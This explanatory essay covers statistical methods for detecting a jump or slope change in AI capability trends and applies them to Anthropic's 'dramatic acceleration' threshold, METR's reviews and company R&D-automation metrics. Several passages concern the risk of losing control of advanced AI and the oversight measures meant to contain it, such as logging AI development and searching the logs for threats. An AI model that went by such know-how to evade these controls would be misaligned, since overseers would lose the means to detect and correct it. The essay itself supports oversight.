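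For **a level jump**, the new questions and equal treatment matter most. Suppose a model leads an earlier one by 6 points on a public benchmark, both score around 50%, and the correlation between their results is 0.5. If the lead is real, a test with about 540 new questions would confirm it 80% of the time. The analyst should then compare the new model with the whole earlier trend and report how far above the trend line it falls, both in months of progress and relative to the usual scatter. Outsiders should also test the same version of the model that the developer tested, which was a problem with Claude Mythos Preview.

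Evidence of a **slope change** has to include later models, because one model is not enough to show that the pace has changed. It also requires the most careful statistics, because the analyst usually has to search for the date of the change.

### A recipe for testing a trend

Anyone with a list of scores and release dates can measure how often their own method raises a false alarm. The steps are:

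1. **Fix the analysis.** Write down which models and scores to include, where the series starts, and whether to look for a level jump, a slope change or both.
2. **Fit the no-jump model.** This will often be a straight line. Record how far models scatter around it, and whether a model above the line tends to follow another one above the line.
3. **Simulate at least several thousand histories without a jump.** Keep the real release dates and the gaps in the data. Give the simulated models the same scatter and the same runs of good or bad luck as the real ones. If the real analysis uses only record scores, keep only the records here too.
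4. **Run the full search on each history.** This means every breakpoint, starting year and metric that the analyst tried on the real data. Save the largest test statistic from each history.
5. **Set the threshold.** With 10,000 histories and a false-positive rate of 5%, it is the 500th-largest of the saved values. The real data raise an alarm if their own largest value is higher.
6. **Measure the power.** Add jumps of known sizes to the simulated histories and count how often the search finds them.

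Running more simulated histories gives the analyst a more accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. With 1,000 histories, if the estimated rate is 5%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%, while 10,000 histories reduce the margin to about 0.4 percentage points either way. If the analyst plans to repeat the test every month for a year, each simulated history should include all twelve tests.

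The noise in step 3 is the hardest part to get right. Carry-over from one period to the next more than tripled the threshold Christiano needed for economic growth, and an AI series may be too short to estimate the carry-over. It makes sense to try several plausible kinds of noise and use the highest threshold. But if the real data contain a bend, a straight line fits them badly, so the scatter around it looks too large and the test is less likely to detect the bend. Estimating the scatter from models released before the suspected date avoids this, though it leaves fewer models to work with.

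Step 6 matters because an analyst who finds no jump may simply have had too little data. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, a new model appears every two months, and models scatter around the trend by 2 points. To allow for the search, the analyst raises an alarm only if the new slope is at least three standard errors steeper than the old one. The approximate power is then:

| Months since the change | Pace 1.5 times as fast | Pace twice as fast |
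|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 42% |
| 6 | 25% | 95% |
| 12 | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old trend is known exactly, the search finds the right date and the models' errors are independent. A scatter of 4 points lowers the chance of detecting a doubling after six months from 95% to 25%. Even with the smaller scatter, the test would miss a doubling more than half the time after four months.

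### Proposals for measuring AI-driven acceleration

To find out what changed the trend, researchers need data on how AI companies work, because a test of the trend can't identify the cause. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 kinds of measurement, including controlled comparisons of people and AI on research tasks, how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes on capital such as computers. They stress that no single metric is reliable but that several together can compensate for one another's weaknesses. They recommend that companies start tracking the metrics now and that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive ones. Starting early also helps statistically, because a metric first tracked after a change has no earlier trend for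 comparison.

Companies have published some figures of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that computing power had become more available over the same period, so AI assistance may explain only part of the increase. Running more experiments also may not speed up progress proportionally. OpenAI has called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI.

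Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the R&D work AI does, from 0 (no involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the share at level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Steady improvement could produce this apparent jump, because many similar tasks could cross the level 4 threshold within a few months. Showing the share of work at every level over time would help readers judge whether progress was steady. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

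In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees the lack of standards as the main obstacle to independent checks. Auditors can only verify a claim that is specific enough to be true or false, and she argues that AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk. In October 2026, METR tried to supply some of that structure by proposing broad questions about AI-driven acceleration that it thinks the public needs to understand to judge the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR then used these questions to organise its November conclusions about Anthropic, starting with the pace of progress (German translation on uncutnews.ch).

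Analysts who agree on the questions can still reach different answers. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Other analysts might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same data, but they don't have access to it.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

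At least one company has made its safety measures depend partly on whether AI progress has accelerated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. In the version that took effect on 8 July, a company reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automation.

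Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if two conditions hold:

- It must "observe or expect" that overall capabilities are improving at twice the baseline rate. The new pace has to be double both the rate that Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

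Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year. Together, these gains have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine, so a year at double the pace would have the same effect as multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9).

Doubling the pace is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier wording could have meant either, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as research, so if research alone doubles overall progress, better algorithms must arrive two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments are equally important,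 so that:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour must rise by the square of the increase in output, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work perhaps ten times faster. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees report, but that figure comes from informal polls.

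The threshold is incomplete as a statistical test because the definition names no index, margin of error or confidence level. Comparing progress with the fastest earlier stretch also makes the baseline depend on luck. Suppose capability has risen by a steady 15 points a year, with a new generation every four months and scores that vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. A trend fitted to three generations then has a standard error of 4.2 points a year. On average, the fastest of three such stretches would appear to rise by 18.6 points a year, so a doubling would require 37 points a year instead of 30. Using a longer average as the baseline would avoid this problem, but it would also count an ordinary good stretch as part of the acceleration.

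### The evidence that Anthropic offered in February

Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold even before anyone argued that it had crossed it. In February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling out having crossed an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. Its risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

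METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found this evidence inadequate. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

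Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up only on the high answers is biased even if nobody applies pressure, because it can correct only answers that were too high. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations. METR also objected to the survey's wording, which described the survey's purpose as helping to rule out a higher risk level and referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

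Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but METR objected more broadly that AI could greatly speed up progress without doing so. If AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, the rest of the work could move much faster while people still chose the direction of research.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. For later surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

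### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

By autumn, the argument was about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have met it already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted assessment. She based her view on METR's findings that the rate of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast.

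The measurements can't show whether the pace had doubled. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around its estimate of 1.9 is treated as a probability distribution, there is very roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. That figure leaves out uncertainty about the breakpoint and the index. The policy also requires comparing the new pace with the fastest extended stretch, which would give a lower ratio than METR's comparison with the earlier trend as a whole.

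The words "or expect" let Anthropic decide without settling that question. If the pace is near the threshold and still rising, the company can expect a doubling before it observes one. Anthropic decided on 10 November that it had met the threshold partly because of such expectations, so the decision doesn't contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. As Zinner points out, the system card is about a single model, while the decision is about where the company's research is heading.

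The decision therefore shouldn't count as a new measurement of an acceleration. It matters mainly for what Anthropic has planned to do at this point, which includes ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for threats, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review.

### How likely a jump must be before people act

Someone deciding whether to take precautions can ask for less evidence than someone deciding whether to believe that a jump occurred. Let p be the probability that it is real. Acting on a false alarm costs C_false, and failing to act on a real jump costs C_missed. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper on average when:

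p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If missing a jump does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for taking precautions is a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, probability that a jump happened. Someone can therefore reasonably support precautions even if they think a jump probably did not happen.

Suppose the probability of a real jump is 5% before the test, and the test has 80% power. If the test's false-positive rate is 5%, an alarm raises the probability to 46%, which is well above the threshold for action but still below even odds. If the rate is 38%, as Ho and colleagues found in their simulations, an alarm raises the probability only to about 10%, which is barely enough to justify acting. Acting can also be justified without an alarm. If a doubling had a 20% chance at the outset, the lack of an alarm after four months, with the 42% power calculated above, would lower that chance only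 to about 13%.

The test's sensitivity should also depend on how harmful false positives and misses are, rather than being set to give the conventional 5% false-positive rate. Suppose a real jump has a 10% chance and would be 2.8 standard errors above the old trend. If a miss is as bad as a false positive, the best alarm threshold is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% and detects 73% of real jumps. If a miss is nine times as bad, the best threshold falls to 1.4 standard errors, which raises the false-positive rate to 8% but detects 92% of real jumps.

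*AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) similarly argues that governments should require safeguards now, because waiting for certainty would set an impossible standard of proof. The formula supports the general point but doesn't supply the costs, and people who disagree about the costs will disagree about when to act. They may also start from different probabilities. thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas thezvi had already expected more and was not surprised by METR's estimate.

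One objection to a low threshold is that false alarms are more harmful than they first appear, because people may stop responding to alarms. If a false alarm does one unit of direct harm and a missed jump does nine, the threshold for action is 10%. If each false alarm also creates a 20% chance that everyone will ignore the next real one, it does another 1.8 units of harm, and the threshold rises to about 24%. Even without any loss of trust, the threshold rises from 10% to 18% if precautions prevent only half the damage from a real jump.

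Some precautions may themselves cause harm. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The argument suits a company that wants to keep developing AI, but the harm is real if competitors do carry on.

The formula also gives a different threshold for each precaution. Keeping better records or inviting outside evaluators is a small burden, so a 1% chance of a real jump may be enough to justify it if missing the jump would do 99 times as much harm as taking the precaution. A long pause in development would need a probability above 50% if it would do as much harm as it might prevent. Anthropic's policy allows for this graduated approach, suggesting that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding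 safeguards.
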